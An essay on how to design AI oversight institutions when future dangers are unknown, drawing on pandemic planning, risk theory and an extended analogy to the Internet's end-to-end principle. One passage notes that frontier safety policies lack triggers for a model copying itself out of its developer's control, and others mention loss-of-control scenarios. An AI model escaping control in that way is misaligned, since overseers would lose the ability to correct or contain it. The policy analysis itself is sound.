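# Designing AI oversight institutions for an unknown future

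## The design question and the terms it needs

AI oversight institutions are the public bodies and legal duties through which governments monitor the companies that build advanced AI models. Most are very new. The UK turned a task force into its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York followed with their own laws. Their designers have had to choose how to build them before much has gone wrong. They can fit an institution to the dangers people expect, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or try to build one that would still work against a danger nobody had listed.

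The UK's pandemic planning shows how preparing for one expected threat can fail. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the government had only one pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and focused on one type of pandemic, and that it virtually abandoned this strategy on first contact with the virus. The country also lacked a scalable system for testing, tracing and isolating people, which would have been useful against many diseases. Hallett blames convoluted structures and groupthink as well, so a broader plan might have failed too.

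### What the institutions do

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, preferably before release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which researchers have AI agents attack a practice version of a corporate network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and the researchers record how far the agents get.

Regular reporting happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that California and New York require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks.

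An event triggers incident reporting. The EU AI Act, for example, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

The choice of design affects each oversight function differently. A legislature can write an incident-reporting duty that covers any event causing serious harm. It is harder to make an evaluation that general, because each test has to measure something specific.

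### Two questions, four combinations

Arguments about oversight tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a design is general or threat-specific. A general design works whatever the threat turns out to be, while a threat-specific design has duties, tests or definitions written for particular expected dangers. The second is how much the design does. A minimal design does as little as possible centrally and leaves the rest to others or to later decisions, while an extensive design does a great deal itself, such as licensing and inspecting companies.

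What an agency may look into and how much power it has are separate questions, and real institutions fill all four combinations of broad or narrow scope and strong or weak powers. People merge the questions because an agency that may look into anything sounds as if it must be powerful.

| | Minimal | Extensive |
|---|---|---|
| General | OECD tracking of AI incidents in the media | US Food and Drug Administration approval of new drugs |
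| Threat-specific | California's law on frontier developers' safety policies | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing of power plants |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, tracks AI incidents that the media report. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists synthetic media, child safety, fraud and labour market disruption among the subjects this tracking has covered. A new kind of harm could appear in the OECD's records as soon as journalists wrote about it, but the OECD would have no power to do more than record it.

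The Food and Drug Administration is just as open about the kind of harm, and far heavier. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the agency that the drug is safe and effective, and a side effect that no doctor has seen before counts as much as a familiar one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works around a known hazard, and plant operators must follow its regulations and detailed guidelines to get a licence. (It has moved towards broader principles over time, Schuett and colleagues add.)

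California's law mainly requires documents, and only about catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, California and New York both define these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This placement is the least certain of the four, because a harm of that size could have an unexpected cause. But California counts property damage from a single incident, so losses that build up slowly across many users would not qualify.

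Both scales are matters of degree. Budget is separate from both, because a government can spend heavily on expert staff while asking very little of companies.

### Why the list of dangers stays incomplete

An insurer selling fire cover does not know which houses will burn, but has a fair idea of how many will. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for situations like this, where people know the distribution of outcomes from calculation or past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar cases to count.

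Knight thought people could still form an opinion of the odds in such a situation and act on it. Deep uncertainty is a more severe state in which people cannot list the possible outcomes or agree on their probabilities. Knight also allowed for this in a passing remark about events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

AI forecasts have had this kind of trouble. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the problems in a test called FrontierMath for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over a quarter of them, compared with 2 percent for earlier models. The OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and Xavier reports that the OECD attached no probabilities to them.

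Official risk planning handles this badly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment requires a likelihood for each entry, so it can't include a danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it also excludes emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. They call this way of planning "predict-then-act". They favour "monitor-and-adapt", in which planners look for measures that would work across many possible futures, then revise them when agreed warning signs appear.

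Waiting for better knowledge can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from error.

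Experience since then only partly supports his view. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of cases and finds that control has often worked where a new technology caused harm by a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and where engineers could build precaution into equipment and routines. Control has worked less well for newly discovered mechanisms of harm and for capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, look like a clear example of diffuse capability.

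In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant defined the pacing problem as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

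The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are different problems for anyone designing an institution, although some writers treat them as one idea, as the Technology Liberation Front does in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). A parliament that could pass a bill overnight would have no pacing problem, but in the early years of a technology it would still not know what to put in the bill. Powers to amend rules quickly help with slow law, but an institution also needs information to decide what the rules should be.

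Rules that are easy to amend can also be easy to revoke. Kolt and colleagues compare how different AI frameworks allow for change. The EU AI Act is hard to amend, though officials can update certain provisions without reopening the whole law. A US president can change an executive order at will, and President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

### Where people stand

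Xavier notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench a weak measure and waiting may allow people to come to harm. People who accept that description still draw very different conclusions from it.

Supporters of permissionless innovation, such as the writer Adam Thierer, want developers to be free to build without asking permission first. Government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock object that almost nobody would extend this freedom to nuclear weapons, and that an AI system of comparable military importance would need some regulation too.

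The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. In its strictest form, nobody may do anything that might be dangerous until they have proved it safe, which would stop the most advanced AI for the foreseeable future. Under the EU's milder version, regulators weigh the downsides of regulating against the downsides of not regulating.

Supporters of anticipatory rules believe regulators can foresee enough to write rules before harm occurs. Accurate foresight would let regulators prevent damage that others would have to repair. But if they foresee the wrong things, the rules may resemble the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which covered digital audio tape recorders but not the computers people later used to copy music.

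A fourth camp would build capacity first and write rules later. Winter and Bullock take this approach in their own proposal, "radical optionality". Schuett and colleagues partly share it. They would start with broad principles under close supervision, urgently build up the regulators, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows.

Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead regulators can predict and how hard it is to undo a rule once it is in force.

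### The case for naming the threat

Deep uncertainty seems to favour general design. There is nevertheless a strong case for threat-specific design, and it begins with measurement.

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common yardstick for the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. For misuse by criminals or terrorists they use expected harm. For each route of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They then subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the routes:

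added harm = sum over all routes of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year by one route, that 1 in 100 succeeds, and that each success costs 2 million dollars. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3 in 100 adds another 40 million. An auditor can dispute any of these numbers, and a regulator can set a ceiling on the total. But nobody can estimate the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success for a threat that hasn't been identified.

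Naming a threat is not always enough to produce an estimate, though. The method gave usable estimates for cyberattacks, using illustrative values that the researchers chose. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a figure, even though these are among the most familiar threats in AI policy. For AI that automates AI research, which could make many dangers worse, they dropped the harm model and proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress. That measure is fairly general, but an outsider could still audit it, so oversight does not have to be designed around a specific threat to be testable.

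Exact terms make rules easier to enforce. Schuett and colleagues find that regulators can usually check a specific rule more easily than a broad principle, and that companies know better what is expected of them. Vague or mismatched terms cause trouble even among companies willing to comply. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk depends on additional harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A rule such as "test every model before release" can be exact about what a company must do without specifying the danger. The company still has to decide what to test for, and it usually bases that decision on a named threat.

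Exact terms also restrain the regulator. Specific rules limit officials' discretion, whereas broad principles can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions. An agency with authority over "any serious danger from AI" could use that phrase to justify acting against a company that had merely displeased the government. This would be much harder if the statute named a specific danger, such as chemical weapons.

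Knowing the hazard also makes preparation more effective, because people can plan in detail. US laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow a system of Biosafety Levels, which specifies containment measures down to where the handwashing sinks go. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with zero projected deaths from radiation, although many people in the 1970s thought civil nuclear power was unmanageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the industry's record to redundant safety systems, a small number of plants and technically competent operators. AI only partly shares these conditions, since few companies train frontier models but enormous numbers of people use them.

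The weak point is the list of threats. Companies can game specific rules, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests, but a regulator who catches this can rewrite the rule. An omission from the list is harder to correct because nobody is looking for the missing threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that promises "a compelling case" that its tests have not overlooked any threat model (an account of who or what could cause harm, and how) that carries substantial risk. The evaluation scored the policy's definition of this method at 25 percent, partly because the policy does not explain how the company would make the case.

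Lists also reflect the fears of the day. Of the 15 national planning scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities, 12 involved terrorism. AI companies divide their safety policies by type of hazard, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) identifies events for which these policies have no explicit trigger. One is serious psychological harm among vulnerable users. Another is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, which leaves the level of danger unclear.

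A pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each approach might help. The team rated government capabilities against scenarios from four classes of threat, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. This suggests that broad readiness may help in nearly every scenario but rarely decide the outcome. It does not show that threat-specific design is better, because containment is useful against more than one threat. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the scoring themselves, and describe the ranking as tentative.

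## The end-to-end principle and how it shaped the Internet

The engineers who designed the Internet had to build a network before anyone knew what people would use it for. They kept the network simple and left most of the work to the computers at its edges. The rule behind this choice is the end-to-end principle: a function belongs at the edges if only the edges can carry it out completely.

A computer attached to the Internet is called a host. To send a file, a host splits it into small blocks of data called packets and labels each one with its destination address. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet along. Packets can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order, and the Internet's designers had to decide whether the routers or the hosts should fix these problems.

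### The file-transfer example

Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued for the hosts. The three computer scientists, who had worked together at MIT, presented the paper in Paris in 1981 and published a revised version in 1984. Their main example is a program that copies a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk and hands it to communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where more software unpacks the data and writes it to B's disk. Damage can occur at several points:

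- A's disk may return wrong data because of a hardware fault.
- Software on either computer may make a mistake while copying the data.
- A processor or memory chip on either computer may fail briefly during the copying.
- The network may lose a packet, change some of its contents or deliver it twice.
- Either computer may crash partway through.

A perfectly reliable network would prevent only lost, altered and repeated packets. The programmer could try to guard every other step separately, but would then depend on a lot of software that other people wrote. Doing everything three times would be wasteful when faults are rare.

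Saltzer and colleagues proposed a single check at the end instead. Computer A stores a checksum with the file, a number calculated from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if the contents did. Once computer B has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program tries again. The check works however the damage happened, even if the programmer never thought of the cause.

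The program needs this final check whatever the network does, so checks inside the network can't make the result more correct, but they can make it arrive sooner. Suppose, as Saltzer and colleagues do, that a network loses one packet in a hundred and that the program resends the whole file after each failure. A file of 100 packets has a 0.99^100 chance of arriving intact, or about 37 percent, so it needs about three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts. If the network resent most lost packets itself, so that only one in 100,000 went missing, the larger file would get through on the first attempt 99 percent of the time, and there would be little reason to improve the network further.

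Checks inside the network can also make some applications work worse, because all applications share the network. In a phone call, resending a damaged packet delays the conversation, which is worse than a short gap because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. With a recorded message, the delay does no harm and the listener cannot ask for a repeat, so accuracy matters more. Saltzer and colleagues therefore called their argument a guideline and warned designers to identify the ends carefully.

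"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a fault at MIT, where gateways (machines that did the job of routers) joined several local networks. The system checked each packet on every hop between gateways, because its designers expected errors to arise during transmission, but it did not protect data held in a gateway's memory. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed that the network was reliable, so the errors went unnoticed. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

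The checks between gateways were designed for a specific threat, and they probably worked well against it. But they also led programmers to assume that no general check was necessary.

### From packet switching to TCP/IP

Donald Davies, one of the inventors of packet switching, described the idea in 1967, before it had a name. He wrote that users would provide their own error control, so a network could tolerate losing the occasional packet.

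The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's early packet network, started from the opposite assumption. Its specification made the network contractor responsible for reliable delivery, and each switching computer kept its copy of a packet until the next one confirmed receipt. By 1973 the contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, had conceded that perfect reliability was unattainable. Its engineers had first assumed that only the communication circuits introduced errors, but they learned from experience that the processors, memories and interfaces did too.

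The ARPANET also sent a receipt for every message it delivered. Saltzer and colleagues note that these receipts were never very helpful to applications. A receipt confirmed that the message had reached the other computer, but the sender wanted to know whether that computer had acted on it.

In the 1970s Louis Pouzin's French network, CYCLADES, became the first wide-area network to make the hosts responsible for reliable delivery. TCP/IP, the set of communication rules that the Internet uses, divides the work similarly. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets towards their destination but doesn't guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the hosts, where it confirms which data has arrived and resends the rest. Systems Approach's *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* describes IP as solving one problem, global addressing and routing, and leaving everything else, including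 security, to others. It adds that security features in the original design would probably have missed some real-world threats and slowed adoption. Nobody can test that guess, and the lack of built-in security is one of the critics' main complaints.

### A narrow and a broad version

In the 1990s some researchers proposed "active networking", in which packets would carry small programs for routers to run. Reed, Saltzer and Clark responded with a stricter statement of their end-to-end principle in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments* (1998). They argued that a network layer should carry out a function only if it can do so completely and if all users of that layer need it. The earlier paper's statement of the argument does not include the second condition.

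The legal scholar Barbara van Schewick treats the two statements as different design principles, and in *Internet architecture and innovation in applications* she counts both among the foundations of the original Internet. The only test in her narrow version, which comes from the 1981 paper, is whether the network can perform a function completely. Her broad version adds a second test, whether the function is useful to everyone. If a network could perform some function perfectly but only telephone calls needed it, the narrow version would allow the function into the network and the broad version would keep it out.

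Reed does not remember the principle changing. In *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*, a later mailing-list message, he described the 1998 paper as refining the first paper's point. Whichever account is right, the two rules can lead to different designs.

Van Schewick gives the broad version more credit for the Internet's record of innovation. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2010), she explains that new applications could run without changes to the network. An inventor could write a program, put it on a few computers and see whether people liked it. Network companies had little chance to object, because such a network is "application-blind", as van Schewick puts it on Stanford Law School's website. Its operators cannot see, and so cannot control, which applications people are using.

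Reed and colleagues offer the World Wide Web as their example. Some rival networks of the time, such as SNA and TYMNET, were built around connections like telephone calls. Reed and colleagues argue that the experiments that led to the Web could not have happened if the Internet's designers had done the same. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM), Mallik Tatipamula and Vinton Cerf credit the principle with streaming as well.

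Cerf helped to design TCP/IP, so the strongest praise comes from people assessing their own work. And nobody can rerun the Internet's history with a more complicated network. But the Internet clearly carried applications that its designers had not foreseen and that needed no changes to its core.

### The hourglass model

Textbooks often draw the Internet as an hourglass, with applications such as email at the top and transmission technologies such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi at the bottom. The narrow waist is IP, the common layer through which everything passes. In *On the Hourglass Model*, Beck (2016) tried to explain formally why a thin waist should help, and he published a revised version in Communications of the ACM (2019).

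Micah Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, treats a layer as a set of guarantees. Layer S1 is weaker than layer S2 if everything S1 guarantees follows logically from what S2 guarantees. He writes post(S) for all the applications that programmers could build on layer S, and pre(S) for all the technologies that could support it from below. His Hourglass Theorem states that if S1 is weaker than S2, then

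post(S1) ⊆ post(S2) and pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2)

A weaker layer can run on at least as many technologies as a stronger one but supports at most as many applications. This is because a technology that can supply strong guarantees can also supply the weaker ones they include, and an application that can manage with weak guarantees can also run on stronger ones that include them.

A slow satellite link could support a layer that promises only to try to deliver each packet, but not one that also promises to deliver it within a fiftieth of a second. But a program for remote surgery might need that time limit.

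The theorem shows that a thinner waist can increase the range of systems able to support it from below, but not the range of applications above it, contrary to common belief. Beck therefore starts with a set of necessary applications, N, and looks for a layer S that supports all of them (N ⊆ post(S)) when no strictly weaker layer would. He calls such a layer minimally sufficient. Choosing N is then the most important step, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

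In the Communications of the ACM article, Beck uses the theorem to interpret some of the Internet's later history. Network address translation lets many computers in a home or office share one Internet address, but outside computers cannot normally start a connection to them. This weakens the original guarantee that any host can reach any other, and it rules out some peer-to-peer applications. It still spread almost everywhere, and most users did not miss what they had lost. Multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers, never became available throughout the Internet. Accurate delivery requires routers to keep records of the routes to the receivers, which strengthens the common layer, and several competing methods made it more complicated. Both cases fit Beck's account, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out.

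Beck thinks the Internet supported so many unforeseen applications because its building blocks were general. The designers created them to cover the applications they had in mind, and they turned out to cover many others. Beck has no theorem for this part of his argument, and he wrote in his 2016 draft that designing a layer to maximise the value of all its possible applications "is still an art".

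Beck also found no necessary link between the end-to-end principle and a weak common layer, because moving a function to the edges sometimes weakens the layer and sometimes strengthens it. He explains in *Minimal Sufficiency* (Communications of the ACM) that a simple layer isn't necessarily weak either, because a simple statement can be logically strong. Many pairs of layers can't be ranked by strength, since neither one's guarantees follow from the other's. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) adds that the theorem covers only one of many considerations in network design, and that others may be decisive.

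### Applying the principle to oversight

Saltzer and colleagues gave an institutional example of the principle. Banks audit their accounts to catch mistakes such as a withdrawal from the wrong account. The same audit catches faults in the underlying database, so a bank may not need a costly method of preventing every fault.

Beck applies his own work to AI policy in *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that a voluntary standard should contain only the rules needed to reach an agreed goal, because extra rules reduce the number of places willing or able to adopt it. He extends the warning to regulation, where it has less force because a government can penalise companies that ignore its rules. Tatipamula and Cerf apply the end-to-end principle only to the structure of AI systems. They also call for global governance of AI, with a standards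 body and neutral registries, but they base this on a separate lesson, that no single company or government controlled TCP/IP.

Dividing an oversight system into a common core and specialist edges goes further than anything these writers propose. That division and the pairings in the table are new extrapolations, and the case for the division rests on analogy.

| Internet | AI oversight |
|---|---|
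| Packet format and addresses | A common report format: who is reporting, which model, what happened, whom to contact |
| The ability of any host to reach any other | Access rights: authority to question developers, see records and test models |
| Delivery by routers | Secure channels for confidential reports and test access |
| Applications on the hosts | Specialist bodies that interpret the results, for example in cybersecurity, biology or mental health |
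| Ethernet, Wi-Fi and other links | Developers' own logs and tests, and the laws of different countries |

Interpretation belongs with specialists at the edges because a central office could rarely complete it. For example, a chemist is needed to judge whether a model's answers about a toxic compound would help a poisoner. The office could still sort reports by apparent urgency, which would speed up the specialists' work much as checks inside a network speed up a file transfer. But the MIT fault suggests that if the office confirmed that a developer's report was complete and on time, other officials might assume that somebody had also checked whether the model was safe.

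The two versions of the principle would produce different reporting forms. Suppose someone proposes a box for the name of any pathogen involved. The narrow version would allow it, because a central office could record the name accurately. The broad version would leave the question to the biologists, because it is irrelevant to a report about a cyberattack. Both versions make the core smaller, but only the broad one reliably keeps it general by excluding details specific to particular threats.

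Beck's trade-off also applies to incident reports. A company could file a plain description of an event within hours, before it understood what had happened. If the form also required the cause, the reports would support better statistics, but a company facing something unfamiliar could not complete it. The weakest sufficient form depends on what specialists must be able to do afterwards, such as obtain the logs or rerun the model. Choosing those uses still involves some prediction, but a general right to see logs probably depends less on guessing the threat correctly than a box for pathogens does.

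The analogy is weaker in other respects. A file transfer has an original to compare with the copy, but no such standard exists for a safe model, so the final check would depend on expert judgment. A program can also resend a damaged file, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. Even incomplete checks before a model's release therefore matter more than the checks inside a network do.

New edges are also harder to create in government. A student with a computer could write a new Internet application, whereas a new specialist body needs staff, money and usually legal authority. If a threat is new, there may be no body whose job is to interpret reports about it. Someone in the core would then need to take charge of the reports that no specialist claims, in addition to delivering the rest.

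## What critics of the end-to-end principle found wrong

David Clark, who helped write the original end-to-end paper, was one of the first to ask whether its assumptions still held. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Clark and Blumenthal (2000) observed that the original paper's examples involved two parties who both wanted an exchange to succeed. This was a fair description of the Internet in the early 1980s, when most users were researchers, but by 2000 the network also carried junk email, viruses and deliberate attacks. The change matters for oversight because an AI developer may have stronger reasons than most Internet users to withhold information.

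### Users who do not trust each other

Under a strict reading of the principle, the network delivers a junk email, the recipient's computer accepts it and the recipient deletes it. Clark and Blumenthal point out that the message also disappears if a mail company deletes it earlier. Earlier deletion saves recipients time and connection charges, which they resent spending on mail they never wanted.

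Clark and Blumenthal later explained in *The end-to-end argument and application design* (2011) that filtering in the middle can also work better. A company that handles mail for many people can see that thousands of them have received the same message. It can also stop a virus from reaching a computer with a flaw the owner cannot repair.

Denial-of-service attacks are harder still to handle at the edges. The attacker sends so much traffic that legitimate packets cannot reach the target. Software on the target can discard the attack traffic only after it has filled the connection, so Clark and Blumenthal accept that someone inside the network has to stop it.

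Attackers can also hide their identity by giving a false source address, because a router needs only the destination address to forward a packet and normally does not check the source. Since 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the Internet's technical standards, has recommended that access providers discard packets whose source address does not belong to the customer sending them. The provider pays for this filter but most of the benefit goes to other networks, which helps explain why some providers have not installed it.

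These examples do not refute the principle as Saltzer and colleagues first stated it, because the edges cannot completely stop a flood. Clark and Blumenthal say that an end-to-end argument is inappropriate where only the network can do the job. But the critics are right that, in practice, a network whose core only delivers packets will also deliver attacks, and its users will pay for the defences.

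An oversight office that only forwarded reports would have similar gaps. If five developers each received one complaint that a model had helped someone tamper with a medical device, each might dismiss it as a freak event, while an office with all five complaints could see a pattern. Even a minimal core should compare reports across companies, because nobody at the edges has the information to do it. The office should also confirm who filed each report and which model it concerns, since specialists cannot follow up a report with a false origin.

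### Congestion and cooperation

Congestion occurs when computers send more data than a network can carry. In October 1986, congestion nearly stopped part of the Internet. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. When packets were late, computers sent them again, which lengthened the queues at the gateways and delayed more packets.

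Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, devised a fix that changed the hosts' software and left the gateways alone. In his version of TCP, a host starts sending slowly and speeds up as confirmations come back. It treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and slows down sharply.

Congestion control by hosts depends on each host slowing down for the sake of the others. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* (2002), thought it naive to expect this on a commercial network, where a program that refused to slow down could take the capacity given up by programs that did. He also objected that a host can infer congestion only after packets are lost, and on a wireless link the cause may be radio noise, so the host slows down unnecessarily. Each host also has to discover the state of the network for itself, which makes it too cautious. Moors concluded that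 the network should control congestion, since congestion happens there and its timing and location are easiest to detect there.

So far the hosts have coped better than Moors expected. In a mailing-list discussion, *Is the end to end paradigm appropriate for congestion control?*, Bennett (2013) agreed with him that hosts don't know enough on their own to manage congestion effectively. Another contributor pointed out that Jacobson's method had survived a roughly millionfold growth of the Internet. *Future Internet Congestion Control* (2022) described the prevailing problem as unused capacity rather than overload, which fits Moors's complaint about caution better than his fear of selfish users. One likely reason users cooperate is that TCP comes with their operating system, so most never decide whether to.

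Engineers have also developed a compromise called Explicit Congestion Notification, in which routers mark packets when queues build up. *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument* treats this as consistent with the principle, because the router only measures congestion and the hosts decide how to respond.

Oversight could divide the work in the same way. A central body could measure how often incidents occur across the industry, and each developer could choose its own remedy. But AI developers do not get their safety practices ready-made from a supplier, the way computer users get TCP. A company that skips an expensive precaution may also gain on its rivals, like the selfish program that worried Moors. Voluntary restraint would therefore probably be less reliable among AI developers than among Internet hosts.

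Moors also points out that a check at the ends can reveal that something has gone wrong without showing which component to replace. An AI oversight office that learned of a failure only from its victims would likewise know that a model had caused harm, but it would need the developer's records to find out how.

### Leaving room for conflict

Some conflicts on the Internet arise without anyone acting maliciously. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) gives several examples. Internet service providers must connect their networks to one another while competing for the same customers. Music fans want to swap recordings, but rights holders want to stop them, and governments want to listen to conversations that people want to keep private.

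Clark and colleagues called this continuing struggle "the tussle" and advised engineers not to build a fixed outcome into their designs. People work around a rigid design until it breaks, whereas a flexible one can allow different results in different places. They recommended giving each party choices, such as which company handles its email, and separating the functions that people will fight over from the rest of the system, even if that makes the system somewhat less efficient.

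The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, lacks that separation. It was designed to give machines names that did not depend on their location. Companies then began to treat the names as trademarks, so disputes over brands also became disputes over the names used to find computers.

Giving people a choice does not guarantee that anyone will supply what they choose. Engineers designed a way for packets to request better service, which would have helped phone calls and video, but providers never offered it across the whole Internet. Clark and colleagues suggest that providers would have had to pay for new equipment with no assurance of earning the money back. Customers also could not choose to send their traffic through a provider that honoured the requests.

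Clark and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their advice. The first is that designers may not see a conflict coming. They say only that someone might have predicted the trademark disputes "in retrospect". The second is that no design can be neutral. For instance, a tool that hides which programs a customer is running shifts power from the provider to the customer. A minimal oversight body would also favour somebody, probably the developers, who would keep control of whatever the body did not ask for.

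Like domain names, incident reports could end up serving conflicting purposes. Safety specialists would want to learn from them, while prosecutors and people suing the company would want them as evidence. A company that expected a lawsuit would have its lawyers draft the report, and the specialists would learn less from it. An agency could reduce this problem by keeping the factual notice of an event separate from any inquiry into fault.

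Clark and colleagues also want designers to consider whether others can see each party's choices. They note that even if encryption were widespread, a government that controlled the only Internet provider could still read private messages, but it would have to forbid encryption openly to do so. An oversight body could apply the same idea by publicly reporting each time a developer refused it access. It might still be unable to compel the developer, but legislators would know about the refusal.

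### Turning a guideline into law

Around 2000, lawyers began using the end-to-end principle in arguments about regulation. Cable companies were becoming major suppliers of fast home connections in the United States, and some customers had to pay a business rate to run a web server at home. Clark and colleagues counted almost 6,000 dial-up providers in 2002 and described fears that the average household would soon have only two broadband companies to choose from.

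The American law professors Mark Lemley and Lawrence Lessig argued in 2001 that a cable company that also controlled its customers' choice of Internet service provider would gain power over which new applications succeeded. They wanted regulators to protect the end-to-end design. Clark and Blumenthal recount that Saltzer, who co-wrote the original paper, documented restrictions in cable companies' Internet services and considered them a threat to innovation.

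The law professor Christopher Yoo objected that a general legal duty would prevent designers from judging each case separately, as Saltzer and colleagues had asked them to do. He also thought that networks built for different purposes might compete more effectively than networks that all worked alike. Richard Bennett's *Designed for Change* (2009) accepts that cheap experiments by people with new ideas are essential to the Internet's appeal, but denies that this openness came from a single design decision that forbids operators to manage traffic.

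Van Schewick's answer is partly economic. An operator can profit from blocking a rival's application even when doing so harms the public, so she does not rely on competition alone to keep the network open. Her proposed rule would let operators manage congestion as long as they did not single out particular applications. This answers the objection that any legal rule would inevitably prevent all traffic management, but it still limits the specialised networks that Yoo wanted to allow.

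Geoff Huston, the chief scientist of APNIC, which manages Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, doubts that such networks have much commercial promise. In CircleID's *The End of End-to-End?* he describes two decades in which telephone companies tried to add profitable functions to their networks, and he judges the results abject failures. If he is right, a law against specialised networks would have prevented little of value, but it was also less necessary.

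A legislature could apply minimal design by passing a law that allows an oversight agency only to collect and forward reports. This would protect developers from ever-growing demands, but officials facing an unfamiliar danger could do nothing else until the law was amended. A restriction closer to van Schewick's rule would leave open which functions the agency may add and govern how it treats companies, for example by requiring it to make the same demands of every developer in a similar position.

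### Why the core became hard to change

Every device on the Internet relies on IP, so almost everyone has to act to replace it. The older version, IPv4, has room for about 4 billion addresses. By 1990 the Internet was doubling in size every year, and one important class of addresses was on course to run out in 1994, according to APNIC's *How we measure* (2025).

The IETF decided in 1994 to give IPv6, the next version of the Internet Protocol, much longer addresses and to change as little else as possible. Even these small changes meant that a computer that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so networks have to support both until the whole Internet has moved to IPv6.

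More than 30 years later, they still do. Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) reports that on 28 March 2026, more than half of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 for the first time. According to TechSpot, the share was 50.10 percent, then fell back to between 45 and 50 percent. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42 percent for April, weighted by each country's number of Internet users. Ford's figures by country range from 73 percent in France to 4 percent in Egypt.

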